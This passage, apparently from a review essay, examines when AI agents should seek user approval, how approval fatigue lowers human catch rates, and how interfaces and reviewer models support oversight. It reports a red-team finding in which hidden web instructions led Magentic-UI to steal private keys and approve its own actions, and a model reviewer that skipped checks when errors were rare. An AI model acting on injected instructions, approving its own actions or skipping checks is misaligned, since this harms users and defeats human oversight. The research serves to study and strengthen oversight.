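
People don't always answer correctly. The following extension of Horvitz's method is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Let q be the catch rate, here the probability that the user stops a wrong action, and assume that the user always approves a right one. Asking is then worth

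pB − (1 − p)(1 − q)H − c

Suppose an assistant is right 99 times in 100 (p = 0.99), with B = 10, H = 1,000 and c = 1. Acting without asking is worth 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, slightly worse than doing nothing. If the user catches nine in ten wrong actions (q = 0.9), asking is worth 9.9 − 1 − 1 = 7.9. If the user catches only one in twenty (q = 0.05), asking is worth 9.9 − 9.5 − 1 = −0.6, which is worse than acting without asking, because the prompt takes up the user's attention and stops few wrong actions. Asking is the best of the three options only when q is above 0.11.

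A prompt prevents an expected harm of (1 − p)qH, so it is better than acting without asking only if that amount exceeds c. Designers therefore can't tell whether a prompt helps without knowing the catch rate, q, which experiments show can vary a great deal with the prompt's design.

The assumption that users approve every right action is also too generous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four approval screens in a study of 80 volunteers. A screen that spelled out the combined effect of the agent's steps had fewer unsafe approvals than a conventional prompt (24.2 against 55.0 per cent), but also fewer legitimate ones (85.8 against 91.7 per cent). With the values above, the higher catch rate would add about 3.1 per request and the lost approvals would subtract about 0.6. The median decision also took twice as long, at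 33.2 seconds against 16.3. Even if that doubled c, the more detailed screen would still have a net benefit of about 1.5 per request over the conventional prompt.

However, half the requests in that study were unsafe, while only one in a hundred is wrong in the illustration. Reviewers may check less when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI model that reviewed drafts written by AI. When the model learned that the error rate was 2 per cent, it checked nothing in three out of four cases. People may behave differently, but Bainbridge's evidence on monitoring for rare events suggests that they have a similar problem. If so, making an agent more reliable reduces the value of a prompt, because there are fewer errors to catch and the user catches a smaller share of them.

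Approval fatigue may lower the catch rate too. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who was perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20 per cent. An automatic guard chose which of 125 difficult coding actions to send to the reviewer. When it sent all of them, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions went through, compared with 42 per cent when it sent only 64 per cent of them. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people. If real reviewers tire in this way, each prompt has the drawback of leaving less attention for later ones.

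### Rules in current products

Many products decide when to ask with simple rules about the type of action. Four considerations are common:

- **Reversibility.** Swan, an assistant that works with customer records, asks by default before it deletes or archives something.
- **Scope.** Swan also asks before actions that would set off a lot of further work. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that one shell command can replace many clicks, which makes each mistake more consequential.
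- **Cost.** Agno, which makes software for building agents, gives the example of a $10,000 refund that a designated approver must authorise.
- **Novelty.** Glean, a workplace AI company, advises customers to skip confirmation only for trusted, predictable sequences of actions.

Reversibility, scope and cost are rough measures of H. Novelty is a rough measure of doubt, since an agent is more likely to misjudge an unfamiliar task. Rules based on these measures are easy to explain and don't require the agent to estimate a probability. A rule that the agent must ask before irreversible actions might also interrupt the user rarely. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million actions by agents that use the company's models, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible.

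But these rules ignore differences between actions of the same type. Futurism reported in 2025 that OpenAI's early browser agent, Operator, was supposed to ask before any significant action, such as sending an email. Under that rule, the user has to approve both an emailed thank-you note and an emailed contract, although a mistake in the contract could do far more harm.

OpenAI has since introduced a case-by-case alternative for its coding agent, Codex. When Codex requests permission to act outside its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it normally runs, a reviewer model can assess the request in the user's place. It considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. This saves the user's attention for other decisions, but the reviewer model can also miss actions that should be blocked.

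### When to check a long task

LookOut made one decision per message, but an agent may take dozens of steps, each dependent on the last. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied when such an agent should pause for the user to check its progress. They first watched eight people use existing agents. Participants usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited for it to redo the rest.

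The researchers turned this pattern into a model that places checks to minimise the total expected time. Each step has a probability of success, and once a step fails, all later steps count as wrong. For each possible position of the next check, the model adds up the time needed to confirm the result and the expected time spent finding errors, correcting them and redoing work. It starts at the end of the task and works backwards to find the best schedule.

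Suppose an agent makes a mistake in step 2 of 10. If the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo nine steps (2 to 10). If the user also checks after step 5, the agent must redo only four (2 to 5). The extra check wastes a little time if nothing has gone wrong, so it is more useful when steps are slow or unreliable.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the model's assumed success rate for each step was between 87.5 and 93 per cent. Participants took an average of 229 seconds per task with the scheduled checks, compared with 265 when they checked only at the end. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the scheduled checks.

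Scheduled checks reduced the time taken by about 29 per cent when the error came early and about 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 per cent when the error came late. This is a reason to check an agent's understanding of the task near the start.

The model is limited because it assumes the user's checks are always correct (q = 1 in the notation above) and measures only time. It therefore treats emailing the wrong client as no worse than putting the wrong item in a shopping basket if both take equally long to fix. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other costs and requiring a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The assumed error rates reflect agents that completed only about 30 per cent of long tasks. With more reliable agents, users would need fewer checks to save time, but could still need them to prevent serious harm.

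### When to ask for missing information

An agent uses an approval prompt to get permission for an action, and a clarifying question to get information it lacks, such as which of two clients called Chidi the owner means. The answer to a clarifying question can raise p before the agent proposes an action.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of this information changes during a task. They removed a necessary detail from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the expected number of steps. The table shows the proportion of tasks in one of their three benchmarks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

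| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal, such as what to produce | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| An input, such as which data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

An agent that misunderstands the goal does most of its work in the wrong direction, so it needs clarification about the goal early. It can wait longer to ask about missing inputs because it can find some of them by exploring. Telling the agent about a missing input near the end of a task led to worse results than never telling it.

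In 300 further sessions, the agents could choose whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50 per cent of the way through, too late for most questions about goals. Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current agents ask.

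What the system asks also matters. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models tend to ask safe, generic questions that reveal little. Answering "Is there anything else I should know?" takes nearly as much of the owner's attention as answering "Do you mean Chidi Okafor?" but is less likely to resolve the doubt.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a rule close to Horvitz's. Their agent estimates how much the user's answer would improve its decision, then subtracts the burden of asking. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Its largest advantage, 1.36 points on the study's utility scale, came when the burden on the user was high. Dong and colleagues criticise fixed confidence thresholds because these need adjusting for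 each task. Confidence of 95 per cent may be enough for an agent to archive a newsletter but not to recommend a medicine.

*CAPTURE* (2026) presents a formal model of agents that remember users' preferences, in which each question carries a fixed penalty and each answer has a fixed chance of being wrong. In this model, always asking beats never asking only if the answers' error rate plus the penalty per question is below the agent's own error rate.

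When several agents work for one person, their questions compete for that person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search for a missing detail, ask about it, or carry on with other parts of the task. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer. In 864 synthetic cases, a policy that accounted for how the tasks delay one another reduced costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three common rules. The model assumes that the person's answers are correct, so it doesn't account for people answering carelessly after many questions.

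### Do models know when they are unsure?

All of these methods work better if the agent's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that actions it rates as 90 per cent likely to be right are right about 90 per cent of the time. Anthropic has found indirect evidence of calibration in its coding agent, Claude Code, which asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of the times it stopped, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent), and in 13 per cent of cases it stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

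An agent that asks more often on hard tasks may still ask about the wrong things. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. A stricter test would record the agent's confidence before each action and compare it with the outcome.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that nobody knows p, B or H accurately, and small errors in estimating them can reverse the decision. With B = 10 and H = 1,000, acting without asking is worth about +5 if p is 0.995 and about −5 if p is 0.985. At those values, the system makes one error in 200 actions or one in 67, and a developer would need to observe hundreds of similar actions to tell these rates apart. Harm is also hard to agree on. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. It rated 87 of them safe as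 the pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as the cautious one.

A designer doesn't always need precise figures, though. With a catch rate of 0.9, asking is the best choice whether p is 0.995 (where it is worth 8.5) or 0.985 (where it is worth 7.4). Good reviewers make the decision less sensitive to errors in p. Horvitz also lets users and designers set thresholds directly, and Zhou and colleagues suggest updating estimates as the agent succeeds or fails. Neither approach helps much with rare disasters, because there are few past cases to learn from. For those, a fixed rule such as "always ask before deleting an account" is safer than a calculation.

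Another objection is that the calculation leaves out other people, because Horvitz defines the value of an action as its value to the user. If an assistant forwards a discussion of salaries to a client, much of the harm falls on the colleagues whose pay it reveals. A designer can add their losses to H, and company guidance recognises such harms. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, since replaced, included sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person among the errors that its models should avoid (OpenAI, 2025).

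Raising H makes the assistant ask more often, but the person it asks may not object to harming someone else. A salesperson who earns a commission from a misleading email has a reason to approve it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever oversees an output should not benefit from approving it. Agno's refund rule follows this principle by sending the request to someone other than the user. A consumer supervising a personal assistant usually has no independent colleague to ask, so the product needs fixed limits on what it will do even with the user's consent.

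A third difficulty is that c changes from moment to moment. A question that takes two seconds to answer between meetings can break a user's concentration while they are writing. Horvitz anticipated this and measured how long several users spent on a message before they turned to scheduling. The time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages.

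An agent that postpones a question about its goal may do useless work in the meantime, as the results of Gulati and colleagues show. Wang and colleagues' model partly solves this problem. While a question waits, the agent can do work that doesn't depend on the answer and look for the answer itself. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question.

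## Which interface patterns let people supervise an agent?

A good rule for when an agent should check with the user is of little use if the user can't see what the agent is doing or can't redirect it. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim et al., 2025) examined 22 publicly available agent systems from research papers, product releases and open-source projects. It identified six interface patterns that could help users keep control: visible plans and actions, control transfer, watch mode, user-written rules, editable memory and visible sandboxes.

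### The six patterns

An agent can make its plans and actions visible by displaying a trace, a record of its reasoning and steps that the user can follow live or read later. The system has to log each step and present it in terms the user understands. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser in which the user and ChatGPT see the same page. A trace can show misleading reasoning, contain too little detail to reveal a mistake, or contain too much to read.

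Control transfer covers both interrupting the agent and taking over its work. Someone whose agent is buying museum tickets might pause it, choose a time slot themselves and hand the task back. The system has to stop, deal with any half-finished action and register what the user changed. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, offers takeover, but it didn't always work in an early test. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the reviewer was asked to take over and found the interface frozen.

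Watch mode stops the agent if the user leaves while it is working somewhere sensitive, such as an email account. OpenAI included it in two agents that it has since withdrawn, Operator and ChatGPT agent. The system must recognise sensitive sites and detect whether the user is present. If it misses a sensitive site, the agent continues unsupervised, and if it is too cautious, it keeps interrupting the work. Users can also have the page open without paying attention. Feng and colleagues compare these users to Tesla drivers who keep their hands on the wheel while their minds wander.

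Users can write rules for an agent, such as never to use ticket resellers, or to ask before spending more than £50. The system has to check every action against these rules and reject any rule that would disable its built-in safeguards. ChatGPT's cloud browser has a simple version, a list of websites that the user allows or blocks. More flexible rules can be ambiguous. For example, an agent might not count a booking fee towards the £50.

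Editable memory lets users inspect and correct what an agent has stored about them. If the agent has wrongly concluded that a user always needs a child's ticket, the user can delete that entry. The system must keep its memories in a readable form and stop using the ones that users delete. Feng and colleagues give the code editor Cursor as an example of editable memory, and warn that companies could discourage people from using such controls by hiding them deep in a settings menu.

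A visible sandbox shows users that the agent is running in a restricted environment. Ideally, the interface also shows whether that environment is still secure, which requires software that checks for leaks. ChatGPT's cloud browser is separate from the browser on the user's device and keeps its own cookies and sign-ins. Many of the systems that Feng and colleagues examined showed that a sandbox existed, but few reported its condition. Nobody has settled on a good way to measure that condition, and a poor measure could reassure users about a sandbox that no longer works.

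### Buying museum tickets with Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines several of these patterns. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, divides a task among other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. A user might, for example, ask it to buy four museum tickets for Saturday.

The task begins with co-planning, in which the user reads and edits the agent's plan. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator first asks a question, such as whether any of the visitors are children. It then lists its steps in ordinary language. The user might replace a reseller's website with the museum's own. The agent starts only when the user accepts the plan.

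While the agent works, the user sees its progress next to a live view of its browser. They can pause the agent, click on a different entry time and let it continue. The agent can also ask the user for help, for example with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. To minimize interruptions, the developers told the Orchestrator to try its other agents before asking the user.

An "action guard" decides which actions need the user's approval. Developers label each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. Scrolling is never irreversible, so the agent can do it without approval. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user must approve it. Clicking a button might be, so an AI model judges whether each click needs approval. The model should let the agent click to open a calendar but require approval before a click that pays for tickets.

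The user can meanwhile start another session to find a restaurant. A red dot marks any session that needs their input. After the ticket purchase, they can check the date, price and number of tickets by reviewing the agent's steps and screenshots, or ask a follow-up question. They can also save the plan for the next visit.

### How well Magentic-UI worked

Mozannar and colleagues first tested whether help from a user let Magentic-UI complete more tasks. They gave it 162 tasks from GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, and had another AI model play the user. Magentic-UI completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks alone and 51.9 per cent with a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan for each task. It asked the simulated user for help in only 10 per cent of the tasks.

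Besides answering those requests, the simulated user commented on plans, and it supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of tasks. When the simulated user had no solution plan but ran on a stronger model than the agents, the success rate was 42.6 per cent. In both cases, the user knew more or reasoned better than the agent. Users who lack that advantage may not improve the results as much.

The researchers then watched 12 people run three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and comparing the cost of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. Participants often edited the plans to add their preferences. They wanted to approve payments, but half saw no need to approve adding an item to a basket. Four wanted an option besides approving or refusing.

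Participants didn't always correct the problems they noticed. One saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and considered that good enough, which may be sensible. Trusting a doubtful price is riskier because it could make the whole comparison wrong.

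The team also tried 24 attacks, including fake software updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded against the standard version. The sandbox would have blocked the harm even if users had approved the dangerous requests, so this result doesn't show that users are good at refusing them. When the researchers removed the protections, hidden instructions got the agent to steal private keys. They also got it to log into its own interface and approve its own actions, so an approval screen protects users only if the agent can't operate it.

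### Does involving users in planning help?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested co-planning with 248 people and a simulated assistant that ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The six tasks included paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and planning a trip. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, some could correct its actions as it carried out the plan, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

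The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. They considered this trust well calibrated if someone trusted a plan that experts had rated as perfect or distrusted one with a flaw. Participants made the right judgement about 50 per cent of the time, whether or not they could edit the plan. Half of the original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted all of them without reading them would also have scored 50 per cent. The results for individual tasks suggest that many participants came close to doing this. Participants were right at least 75 per cent of the time on each task with a perfect plan, but at most 27 per cent of the time on each task with a flawed one.

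The measure is imperfect, though, because it counted trusting the credit card plan as a mistake. The plan had a flaw, but trusting it was reasonable, since the assistant still got the right result 78 per cent of the time when nobody intervened.

Editing helped when the original plan was flawed. In a currency task, the plan combined two transactions in one step, so the assistant skipped one of them and always failed. When participants could edit the plan, the assistant succeeded in 10 to 13 per cent of cases. But edits also made good plans worse. In the alarm task, the success rate was 89 to 95 per cent with the original plan and 75 to 82 per cent when participants could change it. Some of this drop may come from the study's strict plan format, which required each main step to correspond to exactly one action.

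Correcting actions helped with a different kind of error. The trip plan was perfect, but the assistant often chose the wrong itinerary when carrying it out. The success rate was 22–23 per cent when users were involved at that stage and 3–6 per cent when they weren't. But across all six tasks, neither form of involvement reliably improved the results, and participants who were involved in both found the work more demanding.

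One possible remedy is to let users revise the plan as results come in. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) does this in a document editor for scientists. The agent proposes steps, such as finding papers and summarising them, and users can edit each step or assign it to themselves. They can also run the steps one at a time, remove irrelevant papers from a result and change the rest of the plan before continuing.

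In a lab study, 16 researchers used both Cocoa and a chat interface with the same agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 for chat. The two systems did not differ significantly in ease of use or usefulness. In Cocoa, participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and spent 15 per cent of the session working on the agent's results, compared with 3 per cent in chat.

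Most participants in the lab assigned every step to the agent, partly because they were curious and short of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa in their own research for a week and kept more steps for themselves, especially important decisions and close reading. They were experts working on their own projects, so they had the knowledge and motivation to correct the agent. The study shows that experts like these value being able to change course, but it did not measure how many of the agent's errors they caught.

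### From Operator to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a test of the model on 100 typical tasks before OpenAI added safeguards. The model made 13 troublesome errors. Eight were easy to reverse, but the other five were irreversible or potentially serious, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder on the wrong date.

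OpenAI's main safeguard was to make its agent Operator ask for confirmation before significant actions. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have. On sites such as email services, watch mode paused Operator when the user became inactive or left the page. Operator also refused some tasks, such as banking transactions.

ChatGPT agent replaced Operator in July 2025. Users could switch between a written record of its activity and a view of its virtual desktop, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives these results for how often the agent asked for confirmation when it should have:

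| Type of action | Asked for confirmation |
|---|---|
| All relevant actions | 91.0% |
| Sending high-stakes communications | 99.9% |
| Changing permissions, such as access to a document | 100.0% |
| Completing financial transactions | 100.0% |

OpenAI considers the 91 per cent figure an underestimate because of limitations in the test. All four figures measure whether the agent asks, not whether the user notices a mistake. OpenAI also estimated that confirmations had reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90 per cent. If every mistake is equally harmful and Operator asks about 92 per cent of them, that reduction would require users to stop 98 per cent of the mistakes they are asked about.

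Once ChatGPT agent entered a sensitive site, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. In their analysis of the 22 systems, Feng and colleagues write that the agent also stopped taking screenshots in watch mode. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, instead describes this protection as part of takeover, so that users could type passwords in private. OpenAI also turned off memory when it launched the agent, to prevent malicious web pages from extracting personal information.

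The same help page now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which includes the cloud browser. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT asks by default before it visits a new website. Users can instead have it check addresses itself and ask only about those that seem unsafe. They can also allow every site, which OpenAI doesn't recommend. Under every setting, ChatGPT is meant to ask before confirming a booking or making a payment. Users can take over the browser, and they enter passwords in a separate form that the model can't see.

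The biggest change is that the user no longer has to watch. Someone can ask for museum tickets, turn off their phone and return when ChatGPT needs a sign-in or confirmation. The help page doesn't mention watch mode, which would require the user to stay and so defeat the purpose of working in the background. Without it, the user depends on ChatGPT to stop when it should.

### Supervising several agents at once

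Once agents can work unattended, people can run several of them. The 12 people who tested Magentic-UI liked this idea, and one said that watching an agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". But when they returned to a task, some found it hard to work out what had happened, and two suggested a summary of each task's current state. Six agents that each need a decision every ten minutes would interrupt their user every 100 seconds on average, often about a task the user had stopped thinking about.

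One response is to make each decision easier. Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026), in *AgentClick*, present a prototype that gives coding agents such as Claude Code a visual review screen. Users see a plan as cards they can edit or reorder, and an email as paragraphs they can rewrite one by one. They can correct part of a proposal and approve the rest, which is the third option that some Magentic-UI users wanted. They can also do this from a phone while the agent runs on a remote server. Zhuang and colleagues demonstrated AgentClick with three examples but did not test it with users.

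Another response is to ask users for approval less often. By default, Claude Code requests approval for every file it writes and every command it runs, so users can't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a mode in which a reviewer model checks each action instead. The developer and blogger Willison prefers this to constant prompts because of approval fatigue, but notes that the reviewer model still misses some dangerous actions.

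### What experienced users do

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, more experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval more often, but they also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with about 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9 per cent. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

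Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when necessary. The reasons for the interruptions partly support this view. In 32 per cent of interruptions, the largest group, users provided missing technical information or corrections. But in 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

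The higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users supervise better. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who has turned off approvals has to interrupt. Some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The study covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day.

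The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns pass without intervening. This could mean that they miss many errors or that few turns contain any. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know how many harmful or wrong actions Claude took and what share of them users stopped.

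The findings may not apply to other kinds of work either. Programmers can test code before they release it, whereas someone whose agent sends emails may learn of a mistake only from the recipient. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, people appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of the simplest actions but only 67 per cent of the most complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled people as involved when they were not.

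### Should the law require these patterns?

Feng and colleagues argue that regulators should make some of the patterns mandatory. Laws already regulate other interfaces, for example by requiring an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Such a rule also affects the underlying system, because a company has to build the function behind a button for the button to work. Many developers already provide some of the patterns to make their products easier to use, but a legal requirement would stop them from removing a pattern when it became inconvenient or reduced sales.

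They recommend starting with the patterns that companies have the least reason to adopt voluntarily, such as reports on a sandbox's condition. They also want regulators to test how new rules affect users, and independent evaluators to check that each required feature works as intended.

Anthropic argues that it is too early to require specific forms of interaction. It says requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety, and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in avoiding such requirements, but its own data partly support its argument, since many experienced users turn approvals off. The objection applies less to the proposal by Feng and colleagues, which doesn't call for approval of every action. Requiring a pause button or editable memory would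 add little friction for people who don't use them.

Watch mode is harder to defend as a requirement. It would prevent people from letting an agent work unattended in their email or bank account, and it can't ensure that someone who stays is paying attention. But the help page for OpenAI's current browser agent doesn't mention watch mode, which illustrates why Feng and colleagues don't want to rely on voluntary adoption. A company can drop a safeguard when it conflicts with a feature customers want.

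Products also change faster than laws. OpenAI replaced Operator within six months and has since withdrawn its successor, so detailed rules based on either interface would already be out of date. Anthropic's broader standard would last longer but would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would need to run experiments with users to check whether a product met it.

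## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Most agents prompt users to approve one command or call at a time, including most of the 15 systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). These prompts only protect users who read them and refuse dangerous requests. Browsers, phones and hospital computers showed similar prompts long before agents did, and researchers have studied how people respond to them.

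### Earlier warnings

Few people read or understand the permissions a phone lists before it installs an app, according to research that Hossain and colleagues review in their study of approval screens. People also tend to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it looks like ones they have seen before. But some designs for browser security warnings work much better than others, so people don't ignore every warning.

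When a hospital doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn that the drug interacts with another or that the patient is allergic to it, but the doctor can override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode 46.2 to 96.2 per cent of alerts. For drug interaction warnings, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and estimated an override rate of 90 per cent. Another review, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), put the rate at 79.8 per cent.

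Overriding an alert can be the right decision, since the patient may have taken the same combination safely for years. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, prescribers in primary care accepted 40 per cent of 24,849 drug interaction alerts. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2 per cent of them appropriate. The other overrides exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. Across the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent.

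It is also hard to show that repetition causes overrides. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, overrides became more likely with each additional alert. But many repeat alerts concerned patients who had already taken the painkiller without trouble, so the doctors may have had good reason to dismiss them.

Even warnings that doctors usually override can be useful. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient safety research, found moderately strong evidence linking prescribing software that shows such warnings to fewer medication errors, despite high override rates. The override rate alone doesn't show how many dangerous cases people stop.

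### What users of coding agents approve

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people approve requests without reading them. If one request in 100 were dangerous, someone who judged every request perfectly would still approve 99 per cent of them. The best-known figure about approval prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many people click through without reading.

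Anthropic contrasts this figure with the 39 per cent of plans that users reject. This shows that users do refuse things, but they might reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. They rarely have a preference about commands like listing the files in a folder.

Users' settings are clearer evidence that they find the prompts a burden. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. (A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer's operating system.)

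*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. Some reports involved both problems. The collection only includes cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often users prevented damage by refusing.

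### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment created for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

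The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, in which a reviewer model checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. With a sample this large, chance would move the testers' rate by only about two percentage points either way.

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed level. This decline fits approval fatigue, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who saw 50 or more may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at a random point in the session.

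Fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the result. If the testers had kept up their early rate of 17 per cent throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed more than 870. Turan's simulation assumed that the reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, which was far too optimistic. Shorter sessions or regular breaks would therefore not be enough to make ordinary prompts safe.

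A second check is most useful when it catches mistakes that the first one misses, but the testers caught few of the commands that auto mode missed. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. If both had checked every command and either could block it, they would have caught 943, only 6 more than auto mode alone. The testers blocked about 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 per cent of the 116 that it missed.

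In the earlier example, asking for approval was the best option only if the user caught more than 11 per cent of wrong actions. The testers' average of 13.6 per cent is just above that threshold, and their rate after 50 prompts is well below it.

### How much the experiment proves

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, which lets customers run its agent for longer without interruption. That is a reason to check the study's design, which has several weaknesses.

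Most importantly, the testers had little to lose. Deleting a database in a test environment does a tester no harm, while a developer who deletes their employer's database may lose months of work. The testers may also have assumed that the vendor had made the environment safe. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment can't show whether they were more or less careful overall than developers at work.

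The comparison is also incomplete because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, or how many auto mode blocked in the same sessions. Those figures matter because a reviewer that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Separate tests suggest that auto mode rarely blocks harmless commands in ordinary work, but those tests used different commands.

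To supplement the experiment, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only data from users who had agreed to let the company analyse it. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

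These sessions involve real work, but the users chose their own mode. People who prefer manual approval may do so because their work is riskier, which would raise their figure even if they reviewed actions carefully. The comparison also includes only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions per 1,000 would be harmful, which reverses the result. We can't tell which mode is safer without knowing how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

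The difference between 13.6 and 89 per cent is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it. The experiment is good evidence that people who click through prompts during routine coding miss most dangerous commands. It is much weaker evidence about developers who read each command carefully on their own projects.

### Higher catch rates in other studies

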